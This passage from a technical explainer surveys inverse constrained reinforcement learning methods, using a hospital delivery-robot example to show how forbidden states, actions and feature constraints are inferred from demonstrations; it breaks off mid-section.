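# How constraints are specified and inferred in inverse reinforcement learning

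## The problem of inferring what an agent may not do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that steers a car, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a numerical score that the designer attaches to what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour, called demonstrations, and infers a reward that would explain it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which is newer, takes the reward as known and infers constraints, which are limits that the agent kept to even where crossing them would have earned it more. Researchers also call this task inverse constraint learning or constraint inference. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists eighteen methods for it, sixteen of them dated 2021 or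 later.

### Why infer a constraint at all

An engineer who knows a rule can sensibly write it down if it is as simple as the maximum torque on a robot's joint. Liu and colleagues begin with a harder case, the distance a car must keep from other vehicles when merging onto a highway. No fixed distance is right, because the gap can be smaller in good weather, at low speed and in heavy traffic, but must be larger in bad weather, at high speed and on emptier roads. Most drivers follow this constraint without being able to state it, and recordings of their driving are much easier to obtain than a function that specifies the right distance.

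Other constraints are simple, but nobody thinks to mention them. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, imagine a household robot told to make toast or clean the dishes. A human helper would know not to break the plates, so the owner is likely to leave this out of the robot's instructions. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point with a cartoon. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the shorter route crosses the lower of two bridges. In the real world there is a lion on that bridge, but the lion is missing from the simulator where the agent trains. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. A learner that sees the expert take a longer route than the reward alone would explain can infer that the lower bridge is off limits, without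 knowing why.

An alternative to inferring a constraint is to copy the expert's behaviour by training a model to map each situation to the action the expert took. Liu and colleagues argue against this because small errors lead the learner into situations the expert never met, where it makes more errors, and because a copied policy transfers poorly to an environment with different dynamics. A constraint should transfer better, at least in principle. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give the example of the scene of a car accident, which every vehicle has to avoid, whatever its destination.

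### Markov decision processes and the delivery robot

The usual mathematical description of an agent's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution over starting states, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

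A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, the sequence of states and actions in one run, with total reward

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

A feature map $\phi(s,a)$ assigns each state-action pair a list of measurements, such as the vehicle's speed or the type of ground. A rule based on these features also applies in states that no demonstration covers.

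For example, a delivery robot carries supplies across hospital grounds to a ward. It can take a muddy route of length 3, a grass route of length 4 or a paved route of length 6. The state is the robot's position, the action is its next step, and one feature is the type of ground it is on. The reward is minus the length, so with $\gamma = 1$ the three routes earn −3, −4 and −6. A robot that maximized only this reward would always take the muddy route, but every demonstration takes the paved one.

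### Many rewards, one behaviour

If the reward is unknown, it too must be inferred from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and they characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set is large. The robot's runs could be explained by a liking for pavement, a dislike of mud and grass, or a reward of zero everywhere, which would make all three routes equally good. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They show that the reward can be identified for agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness in their choices, but this requires demonstrations of the same reward under two different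 discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled for a different sort of answer, on which much of constraint inference now rests. They put a probability on every trajectory. The average features under this distribution must match the average features in the demonstrations, and of all the distributions that pass this test they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that shows no preference beyond those the data require. For an environment without chance events the result is

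$$P(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau)}.$$

Under this model, two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The agent usually earns a high reward but sometimes does not. The probability of a trajectory is $e^{R(\tau)}$ divided by the partition function $Z$, the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all trajectories possible in the environment. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward in the exponent by a parameter $\beta$, which measures how closely the agent follows its reward. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect optimiser.

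For the robot with $\beta = 1$, the three weights are $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$, $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ and $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$. The muddy route then has a probability of about 71%, the grass route 26% and the paved route 3.5%. The probability of ten paved runs in a row is roughly $3 \times 10^{-15}$. Lowering $\beta$ does not make such a streak plausible, because even a robot that picked its route at random would produce one only once in 59,049 attempts, so the description of the robot's world is missing something.

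The formula has some support from real behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, over 100,000 miles of driving, on a road network with more than 300,000 states. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route and 77.7% for the next-best model. That lead is small, but the formula is useful for constraint inference because it compares whole trajectories. If three paths of equal reward connect two points, it gives each a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities action by action can give one path a half and the other two a quarter each, because those two share their first turn.

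The formula is exact only for deterministic environments. For environments with chance events, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities, an approximation that holds if randomness has little effect on the agent's choices. The robot's world is deterministic, so the exact version applies.

### What constraint inference takes as given

Scobee and Sastry define the inverse problem for constraints as finding the constraints that most likely need to be added to a Markov decision process, with a given reward function, to explain a set of demonstrations. They call the original process the nominal model. It can be generic. For example, a general model of cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h, while a particular road has a limit of 100 km/h and a particular car's engine cannot deliver the accelerations the model allows. The nominal model can also be a baseline, which is a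 snapshot of the same system at an earlier time. In one experiment, they learned the reward from people walking through an empty space, then looked for the obstacle that had since appeared there.

In the hospital, the nominal model is the map with its three routes and the reward of minus the length. If the two shorter routes are off limits, only the paved route remains, its probability rises from 3.5% to 1, and the demonstrations are exactly what one would expect. (Demonstrations rarely single out one constraint, and a good deal of the research deals with that.)

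Chou and colleagues reach the same conclusion without probabilities. If a demonstration is optimal among the permitted trajectories, then any trajectory that costs less and obeys all the known rules must break an unknown one. They also allow the demonstrator to be suboptimal, with a cost that exceeds the best permitted cost by up to a fraction $\delta$. What we can infer from the robot's runs depends heavily on $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$, the best permitted route costs at least 6/1.2 = 5, so both shorter routes must be forbidden. With $\delta = 0.75$, it costs at least 3.4, so the muddy route must be forbidden but the grass route may be permitted. With $\delta = 1$, the muddy route could be the best permitted one, so we can't infer that either route is forbidden.

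This arithmetic requires a reward, and most work in the field assumes that the reward is known; *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still does. If both the reward and the constraint are unknown, many combinations of the two fit the same demonstrations. The paved demonstrations could come from a robot that minimises path length under a ban on soft ground, or from an unconstrained robot whose reward favours pavement. Chou and colleagues add that when the cost is unknown, one cannot tell whether a demonstrator made a detour to avoid a penalty or because the detour had a lower cost under its own objective, and what is learned from such a detour is hard to transfer to tasks with other costs. Assuming a known reward is also practical because most reward functions, in the words of Anwar and colleagues, have the form "do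 this task while not doing these other things", and usually only the second half is hard to write.

The inference depends heavily on this assumption. If the robot prefers pavement because its wheels wear out more slowly there, and the reward omits wear, the inference will turn this preference into a ban. A baseline model reduces this risk because its reward comes from data, but it requires demonstrations from before the constraint applied.

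Some methods do not need a known reward. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner and colleagues (2023) compute the feature expectations of each demonstrated policy, meaning the expected discounted sum of each feature. They show that for limits on expected costs the set of safe policies is convex, so any weighted average of these feature expectations is also safe. The agent can then optimise any new reward within the region these averages span, but everything outside that region counts as unsafe. If the demonstrations show only the paved route, the region is a single point. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can do little more than replay the expert and might do very badly on a new task. Other researchers infer the reward and the constraint together, which, as Liu and colleagues note, makes both more ambiguous. One such method obtains a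 unique constraint only by assuming that the reward and the constraint are linear in their parameters.

### The form of a constraint and the method that infers it

Constraints come in four main forms. A forbidden set contains state-action pairs that may never occur, such as driving onto particular squares of the hospital grounds. A feature constraint forbids or bounds certain values of a feature wherever they occur. A ban on mud, for example, covers every muddy patch, including those that no demonstration went near. A cumulative constraint assigns each step a cost, such as the dirt the wheels pick up, and keeps the expected total within a budget. A trajectory constraint is a condition on the whole run that need not reduce to a sum over steps, such as a rule that a robot that has crossed mud must pass over a cleaning mat before entering the ward. Constraints also differ in whether they hold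 in every run (hard constraints) or on average over runs (soft constraints).

The form of a constraint is separate from the method that infers it. Many methods share a loop, which Liu and colleagues illustrate on a grid and which works the same way in the hospital. The first round plans without any constraint and produces the muddy route. No demonstration goes there, so the learner marks it as off limits and plans again. The second round produces the grass route, which the learner rules out for the same reason. The third produces the paved route, which agrees with the demonstrations, so the loop stops. After the first round, the learner could have marked the squares along that route, mud in general, or an amount of dirt. The designer decides which by choosing a form before the loop starts, and the choice matters when the robot meets mud somewhere else.

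Conversely, quite different methods can infer the same form of constraint, a set of things that must never happen. Scobee and Sastry rank candidate constraints by how likely each makes the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model, and add them one at a time. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells, sample trajectories that score better on the objective than the demonstrated ones, and search for a labelling of the cells in which every demonstration stays in safe cells and every better-scoring trajectory passes through at least one unsafe cell. Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to classify state-action pairs as permitted or not.

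The training procedure can obscure which form of constraint a method infers. Anwar and colleagues search for a forbidden set of state-action pairs, but their network outputs values strictly between 0 and 1, so every pair has at least a slight cost and no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero. During training they therefore solve a softer problem, with a very small budget on the expected cost. Someone who looked only at the training procedure would mistake the result for a cumulative constraint.

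## Constraints as forbidden states and actions

The simplest form of constraint is a list of what may never happen. Scobee and Sastry define it as a set $C \subseteq S \times A$ of state-action pairs and build it from small pieces. A state constraint contains every pair with a given state, so it puts that state off limits whatever the agent would do there. An action constraint contains every pair with a given action, so it rules the action out everywhere:

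$$C_{s_i} = \{(s,a) \mid s = s_i\}, \qquad C_{a_i} = \{(s,a) \mid a = a_i\}.$$

A speed limit is a union of state constraints, one for each speed above the limit. An engine too weak for hard acceleration gives a union of action constraints. Since the union of two sets of pairs is again a set of pairs, a long list of rules is still a single constraint. (Features fit into the same scheme, as the set of pairs that produce a given feature.)

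### How a ban spreads backwards

To impose $C$, Scobee and Sastry delete the offending actions from each state:

$$A_s^C = A_s \setminus \{a \in A_s \mid (s,a) \in C\}.$$

Any planning method can then run as before, with fewer actions to choose from. A state constraint deletes every action available in the forbidden state, so an agent that reached it could do nothing. Scobee and Sastry call this an empty state and treat every trajectory that visits one as invalid. In a deterministic environment, the agent knows where each action leads and will not take one that ends in an empty state, so Scobee and Sastry delete those actions too. This may empty more states, so they repeat the step until nothing changes.

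Suppose the muddy route goes from the start into a narrow passage where the robot cannot turn round, then over a square of mud to the ward. Forbidding the mud square leaves the robot with no permitted action in the passage, so it may not enter the passage either. It has to choose another route at the start, two steps before it would have reached the mud.

### The likelihood of the demonstrations

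Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint set that is most probable given the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. If no set is more plausible than another beforehand, Bayes' rule makes this the set under which the demonstrations are most probable. For $N$ independent demonstrations, the maximum entropy model gives

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\tau)}\, \mathbb{1}^C(\tau), \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau} e^{R(\tau)}\, \mathbb{1}^C(\tau),$$

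where $\mathbb{1}^C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory obeys $C$ and 0 if it does not, and the reward has absorbed the parameter $\beta$.

If $C$ rules out even one demonstration, the whole product is zero. If it rules out none, the product is the same for every $C$, because the reward is known, and only $Z(C)$ varies. The likelihood is therefore highest when $Z(C)$ is smallest. Each trajectory that $C$ rules out takes its weight $e^{R(\tau)}$ out of the sum, so with $\Xi_C^-$ for the set of those trajectories and $P$ for probabilities under the nominal model,

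$$\frac{Z(C)}{Z(\emptyset)} = 1 - P(\Xi_C^-).$$

The best constraint set removes the most probability from the nominal model without excluding any demonstration. It therefore bans the behaviour that is most likely under the nominal model but absent from the demonstrations.

For the robot, with $\beta = 1$ and ten demonstrations of the paved route, the figures are as follows.

| Forbidden | Muddy route | Grass route | Paved route | Probability of ten paved runs |
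|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| The mud square | 0% | 88.1% | 11.9% | about $6 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| The mud and grass squares | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Banning the grass square first would have raised the paved route's probability only to 4.7%, so the mud square is the better single choice. However, every trajectory that uses the mud square also uses the passage, and vice versa, so banning either one gives the same likelihood and the likelihood provides no basis for choosing between them.

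### Adding one constraint at a time

If $C$ may be any set of state-action pairs, the likelihood is trivially maximised when $C$ contains every pair absent from the demonstrations. Adding such a pair never excludes a demonstration, and it may exclude other trajectories, which makes the demonstrations more probable. With this $C$, the robot could never leave the squares of the paved route, even to make way for a stretcher.

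One remedy is to consider only constraints from a predefined library of plausible ones. Another is to subtract a penalty for each constraint in the set, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Scobee and Sastry instead use a greedy procedure in which each candidate constraint bans a single state, action or feature. In each round, they calculate the share of trajectories under the current model that would violate each candidate. They discard the candidates that any demonstration violates, add the remaining one with the largest share, and recompute the model.

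The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues gives the expected number of visits to each state, so a trajectory that crosses the mud five times counts five times. Scobee and Sastry changed it to count each trajectory once, at the first crossing, because one crossing is enough to rule the trajectory out.

Choosing the best combination of $i$ candidates is a case of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a fixed number of sets so that together they cover as much weight as possible. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact algorithm is known, but the greedy procedure has a guarantee. If $\hat{C}_i$ is its choice after $i$ rounds and $C_i^*$ the best choice of $i$ candidates, then

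$$P(\Xi^-_{\hat{C}_i}) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}\right) P(\Xi^-_{C_i^*}).$$

The factor is 1 for $i = 1$, where the greedy choice is the best one. It is 3/4 for $i = 2$ and falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, as $i$ grows.

The loss comes from overlap between candidate constraints. Suppose there are six equally likely routes that no demonstration takes. Three go through an east gate and three through a west gate, and two from each group also cross the same lawn. The greedy procedure bans the lawn first, because that removes four routes, and then one of the gates, which removes a fifth. Banning the two gates would have removed all six. A third round would ban the other gate, but the lawn would stay on the list even if the gates were the only real constraints. The bound applies only to the amount of probability removed, so it doesn't guarantee that the inferred constraints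 are correct.

The procedure also needs a rule for when to stop. The likelihood itself is a poor guide, because it depends on the number of demonstrations even when they are all alike. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of trajectories in the demonstrations, $P_\mathcal{D}$, and the distribution that the constrained model predicts, $P_C$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\mathcal{D} \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_\tau P_\mathcal{D}(\tau) \log \frac{P_\mathcal{D}(\tau)}{P_C(\tau)}.$$

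The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. The procedure stops when the next constraint would lower it by no more than a threshold $d$.

A constraint that removes a share $p$ of the probability left in the model multiplies the probability of every surviving trajectory by $1/(1-p)$, so it lowers the divergence by $-\log(1-p)$, using natural logarithms. With the threshold at $d = 0.1$, a constraint must remove more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability to be added to the list. For the robot, the ban on mud lowers the divergence by 1.22 and the ban on grass by 2.13. The divergence is then zero and the procedure stops, leaving the rest of the hospital grounds open.

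### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the procedure on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent moved from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and its reward was minus the distance travelled. From 100 demonstrations and with a threshold of 0.1, the procedure identified a feature constraint, an action constraint and state constraints that agreed with the true ones. It missed a true ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so banning it would have removed almost no probability. The omission does no harm on this task, but an agent relying on the inferred constraints to travel from the bottom-right corner to the top-left one would probably break the rule at once.

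They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten independent draws for each setting. The false positive rate, which is the proportion of inferred constraints that did not exist in the true system, fell as demonstrations were added and rose as the threshold was lowered. More demonstrations help because a permitted cell that 10% of runs would cross has a 35% chance of being absent from ten demonstrations, but only a 0.003% chance of being absent from a hundred. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the divergence could become very small while the false positive rate was high, so a close fit to the demonstrations does not by itself show that the constraints are right. The demonstrations also came from the maximum entropy model that the method assumes, which is the most favourable case.

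Scobee and Sastry also tried the procedure on a harder case, recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and considered only state constraints. The procedure detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor but marked only some of its cells. Marking those cells made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty cells. A lower threshold might have marked the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more empty cells.

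The method requires that no demonstration break the constraint. If the robot had crossed the mud even once in a thousand recorded runs, a ban on mud would give the set of demonstrations a probability of zero, and the method could never infer the ban. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement, since recordings often lack labels separating successful runs from failures.

The method also needs a finite table of states and actions, but the joints of a robot or a human arm move continuously. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) approximates the continuous motion with such a table and runs the same inference on it. The paper reports accurate results on simulated pendulums with two and four state dimensions, even when the demonstrations covered only a small part of the state space.

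### When actions have uncertain results

In an environment with random transitions, an agent may enter a forbidden state by chance. Scobee and Sastry partly address this in an appendix. They assume that somebody selected only demonstrations that obey the constraints, so the data excludes runs that entered an empty state. If an action has a 10% chance of leading to such a state, they set that chance to zero and divide the probabilities of the other outcomes by 0.9. This adjustment models the selected demonstrations, and Scobee and Sastry stress that the real environment does not change.

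The maximum entropy model has a problem of its own here. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t H(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}_{\text{randomness of the environment}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t H(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}.$$

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the total entropy favours actions with uncertain and possibly dangerous outcomes, because these increase the environment's contribution to it. Suppose the robot can reach the ward by a dry path, which always leads to the same place, or by an icy slope, which leads to one of four places with equal probability, and the reward is the same in every case. Maximising the total entropy makes all five trajectories equally likely, so the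 model predicts that the robot will take the ice 80% of the time. Maximising only the causal entropy gives 50%. A learner that expected 80% would treat the absence of demonstrations on the ice as stronger evidence of a constraint than it is. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the causal version for random environments, since it depends at each step only on what the agent already knows.

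McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the method on causal entropy. They also replaced the absolute ban on a state $x$ with a limit on the chance of entering it,

$$P(s_{t+1} = x \mid s_t, a_t) \le \psi(x).$$

At $\psi(x) = 0$ the agent may not take any action that could lead to $x$, and at $\psi(x) = 1$ there is no constraint. Actions need no such limit because the agent always controls which one it takes. The limit applies to each step separately, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. An agent that accepts a 25% risk on each of four steps has a 68% chance of entering the state at least once.

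In place of the partition function, McPherson and colleagues use a value $V_t(s)$ for each state and time, which they calculate backwards from the end of the run:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s')\right], \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a \text{ permitted}} e^{Q_t(s,a)}.$$

The agent takes a permitted action with probability $e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$. To score a candidate constraint, the method divides $e^{V_0}$ at the start with the constraint by $e^{V_0}$ at the start without it. This ratio replaces the earlier $Z(C)/Z(\emptyset)$, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest ratio. One backward pass gives the ratios for all candidates, and the computation grows with the number of states and actions at the same rate as in the deterministic method.

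The method can also infer $\psi(x)$. Lowering the limit never reduces the likelihood of the demonstrations unless it excludes one of them, so McPherson and colleagues set $\psi(x)$ to the largest risk of entering $x$ that the expert accepted in any demonstration. They raise it where necessary so that every neighbouring state has at least one permitted action. If the paved route runs beside a ditch and the riskiest step the robot took had a 10% chance of sliding in, the inferred limit is 10%. The method would infer the same limit for an expert who would have accepted 20% but never had reason to.

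McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a different, random direction. The first three inferred constraints raised the likelihood of the demonstrations steeply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth constraint was still true, but the sixth was a false one at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. True constraints outside that area went undetected. Because $\psi$ was fixed at 0.25 for all states, the results are little evidence of how well the method can infer an expert's tolerance for risk.

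### From a table to a neural network

Testing candidates one by one is impossible when states and actions are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator $\mathbb{1}^C$ with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, which outputs a number near 1 for a permitted pair and near 0 for a forbidden one. The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its pairs:

$$\zeta_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \zeta_\theta(s_t, a_t).$$

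A single pair scored near 0 brings the whole trajectory's score close to 0, just as one step into the mud breaks an absolute ban. Unlike a true indicator, the product also penalises long trajectories. A trajectory of 500 steps that each score 0.99 scores less than 0.01.

Substituting this score into the likelihood and differentiating with respect to the network's parameters gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\right],$$

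where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy under the constraints inferred so far. Each update raises the scores of pairs in the demonstrations and lowers the scores of pairs that this policy visits. For pairs that are equally common in both, the two effects cancel. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current network and updating the network from the policy's trajectories, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes inverse constraint learning in terms of the same alternation. The learner needs no table of transition probabilities, only a simulator in which to run the policy.

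Retraining the policy after every update would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse trajectories from an older policy, reweighted by the ratio of the new scores to the old, until the two policies differ too much. To keep the network from forbidding everything unfamiliar, they also subtract a term proportional to $|1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)|$, which pushes scores towards 1 unless the demonstrations support a lower score. This term serves a similar purpose to Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold.

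In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, an agent was meant to drive clockwise around a track and earned a reward of 3 each time it drove onto a golden tile. It stepped back and forth on a single tile until the inferred constraints were added, after which it drove around the track like the expert. Two other experiments used simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant, which has 113 state dimensions. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so Anwar and colleagues banned all positions with $x < -3$. Their method and a baseline adapted from imitation learning both reached the expert's performance while respecting the ban.

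The two methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues applied the Ant's constraints to two other agents, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward. These agents matched the expert only with the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' own method. With the baseline's constraints, they committed no violations but earned less than if they had ignored constraints, which suggests that the baseline had forbidden far too much. Since an overly broad constraint can also lead to zero violations, the reward has to be checked as well.

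Anwar and colleagues still relied on the deterministic formula. The method of McPherson and colleagues handles chance events, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, as Baert and colleagues note in the 2023 preprint of their paper. Doubling both sides of a square grid would make the method about 64 times slower. Baert and colleagues aimed to handle both continuous states and chance events. Their policy maximises reward plus causal entropy, subject to its feature expectations matching those of the demonstrations. Each feature has a weight $\lambda_k \ge 0$, which grows when the policy produces more of the feature than the expert did. The inferred cost of a state-action pair is $\lambda \cdot \phi(s,a)$, and with the budget at zero, any pair with a positive cost counts as forbidden.

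To test the effect of randomness, Baert and colleagues used a grid that sometimes ignored the agent's action and moved it to a random neighbouring cell. As these random moves became more frequent, their method earned slightly less reward and violated the constraints slightly more often, while methods based on ordinary entropy got clearly worse. A sampling method like the one Chou and colleagues proposed recovered the constraints perfectly when there were no random moves, but not reliably when there were.

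The results on simulated robots were less consistent and depended on how heavily the method weighted entropy. A swimming robot broke a constraint in 0.2% of time steps at the best of four weights, but in 33% at a weight ten times smaller and 12% at one ten times larger. A robot balancing a pendulum broke a constraint in at least 11% of time steps at every weight tested. These constraints were meant to be absolute, but a user who picked the wrong weight could end up with a policy that routinely breaks them.

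### Why a list of cells does not carry over

A forbidden set is easy to enforce when the outcome of each action is certain, because the agent only has to check an action against the list before taking it. No reward can outweigh the ban. People can read the list and remove entries that make no sense, such as the three empty cells in the walking experiment. Scobee and Sastry's method ranks bans on both states and actions by how much probability each removes, so the designer does not have to decide in advance which kind to look for.

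A state constraint specifies which state to avoid but not why. If the robot has learned to avoid a muddy square in row 4, column 7, it will still avoid that square after the mud dries, and it will drive through another muddy patch on the hospital grounds if the demonstrations gave no reason to ban it. The constraint may also be wrong for another hospital, where row 4, column 7 may be the main entrance. An action constraint transfers somewhat better, since a robot that may not move diagonally can follow the same rule on any map with the same moves.

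A neural network does not solve this problem by itself. It can extend a ban to neighbouring positions, but if its input is a position, it can only learn which positions are forbidden. Anwar and colleagues could transfer bans to other agents because the forbidden region stayed at $x < -3$, and for the point robot they had to retrain the network on the $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* also represents constraints as functions of the state, so what carries over depends on what the state records. For example, if a robot's state holds only its coordinates, the constraint cannot represent a ban on mud.

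## Constraints on features

To represent a ban on mud, the learner needs a feature that distinguishes mud from other ground. With $F$ for the set of prohibited feature values, a feature constraint is the set

$$C_F = \{(s,a) \mid \phi(s,a) \in F\}.$$

A constraint on features still forbids a set of state-action pairs, so an agent can enforce it by deleting actions, but its description does not depend on a particular map.

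Scobee and Sastry use a simple version in which features are never negative and a constraint forbids every pair that gives one chosen feature a value above zero:

$$C_{\phi_i} = \{(s,a) \mid \phi_i(s,a) > 0\}.$$

This suits a yes-or-no feature such as "unpaved", but not speed, which is above zero whenever the robot moves. For a speed limit, the designer has to add a feature that is 1 above, say, 5 km/h and 0 otherwise, and the learner can only find limits for which such a feature exists. (A limit on how much of a feature the agent accumulates on average over a run is a cumulative constraint, which is a different form.)

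### Ranking states, actions and features together

Scobee and Sastry can compare bans on states, actions and features because they turn all three into bans on features. They replace each of the $k$ original features with an indicator, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and add one indicator for every state and one for every action:

$$\tilde\phi_{\phi_i}(s,a) = \mathbb{1}[\phi_i(s,a) > 0], \qquad \tilde\phi_{s_i}(s,a) = \mathbb{1}[s = s_i], \qquad \tilde\phi_{a_i}(s,a) = \mathbb{1}[a = a_i].$$

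The new list has $k + |S| + |A|$ entries. Constraining a state or an action now means banning its indicator. The paper's 9-by-9 grid had 81 states, eight moves and three features (distance and two colours), which gives 92 candidate constraints of the same form.

A single forward pass through the model scores all the candidate constraints. For each state and time, the algorithm keeps the probability $D$ that the agent is there, and for each indicator $i$ the probability $\Phi_i$ that the agent is there and has already triggered $i$. When an action triggers $i$, the algorithm carries all of $D$ forward as "already triggered", including the part $D - \Phi_i$ that had not triggered $i$ before. At the end of the run, the sum of $\Phi_i$ over all states is the share of trajectories that a ban on $i$ would rule out. The greedy procedure compares these shares. On the grid, it chose a feature constraint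 first, then an action constraint, then four state constraints.

For the delivery robot, the candidates now include "unpaved" as well as the individual squares. Banning the mud square removes 70.5% of the nominal probability, but banning "unpaved" removes 96.5%, so the procedure picks "unpaved" in the first round. The paved route then has a probability of 1, and the divergence has fallen by 3.35, as much as it did with the two separate bans combined.

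On a new map, the robot will avoid all mud and grass without any new demonstrations. It will also avoid gravel, although the demonstrations contain no evidence about it. Separate features for "mud" and "grass" would have explained the demonstrations just as well without banning gravel. If the designer supplies "mud", "grass" and "unpaved" as features, the procedure still picks "unpaved", because a broader ban removes at least as much probability as a narrower one. This choice is cautious, but it could leave the robot unable to reach a ward whose only path is gravel.

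A feature can also fit by accident. If both of the shorter routes run west of the chapel, a ban on "west of the chapel" also removes 96.5%. The two bans then have the same likelihood, although only one of them makes sense at another hospital. A feature constraint transfers well if the designer has supplied the right feature and no misleading one that fits equally well.

### Situations with identical feature values

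Suppose two state-action pairs have the same feature values, so that $\phi(s_1,a_1) = \phi(s_2,a_2) = v$. For any set $F$ of prohibited values, $C_F$ contains both pairs if $v \in F$ and neither otherwise, so no feature constraint can allow one pair and forbid the other. The same holds for a neural network that takes the features as its input, since it gives both pairs the same output. More demonstrations do not help, because the features do not record any difference between the pairs.

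Suppose the hospital's rule is that the robot may cross mud only in an emergency, for example when it is carrying blood to an operating theatre. If the only feature is the type of ground, the learner cannot distinguish crossing mud with blood from crossing it with clean sheets. If the demonstrations include no emergencies, the learner bans mud, and the robot delivers blood late in an emergency. If even one demonstration shows an emergency run across the mud, Scobee and Sastry's method has to discard the ban because that demonstration violates it, and the robot may then deliver sheets through the mud.

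A rule against mud except in emergencies needs a feature for emergencies, but adding that feature may not be enough. A ban on mud still applies in emergencies, a ban on non-emergency runs stops all routine deliveries, and combining bans can only forbid more. The designer would have to supply a combined feature, "mud without an emergency". Similarly, banning a left turn at one junction requires a feature for that turn at that junction, because a state constraint would close the whole junction and an action constraint would ban left turns everywhere.

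A learner does not need combined features if it considers the values of several features at once. If each point in the feature space records both the ground and the urgency, $F$ can contain (mud, routine) without containing (mud, emergency). The learner must then search over regions of feature space instead of ranking individual features.

### Finding an unsafe region from cheaper trajectories

Chou and colleagues developed a method for this search in a 2018 paper, and *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) extended it to higher-dimensional constraints. The method requires the demonstrator's cost function, the system's dynamics and control limits, the start and goal of each task, and the feature map. Any trajectory that obeys the known rules and has a lower cost than an optimal demonstration must contain at least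 one unsafe feature value.

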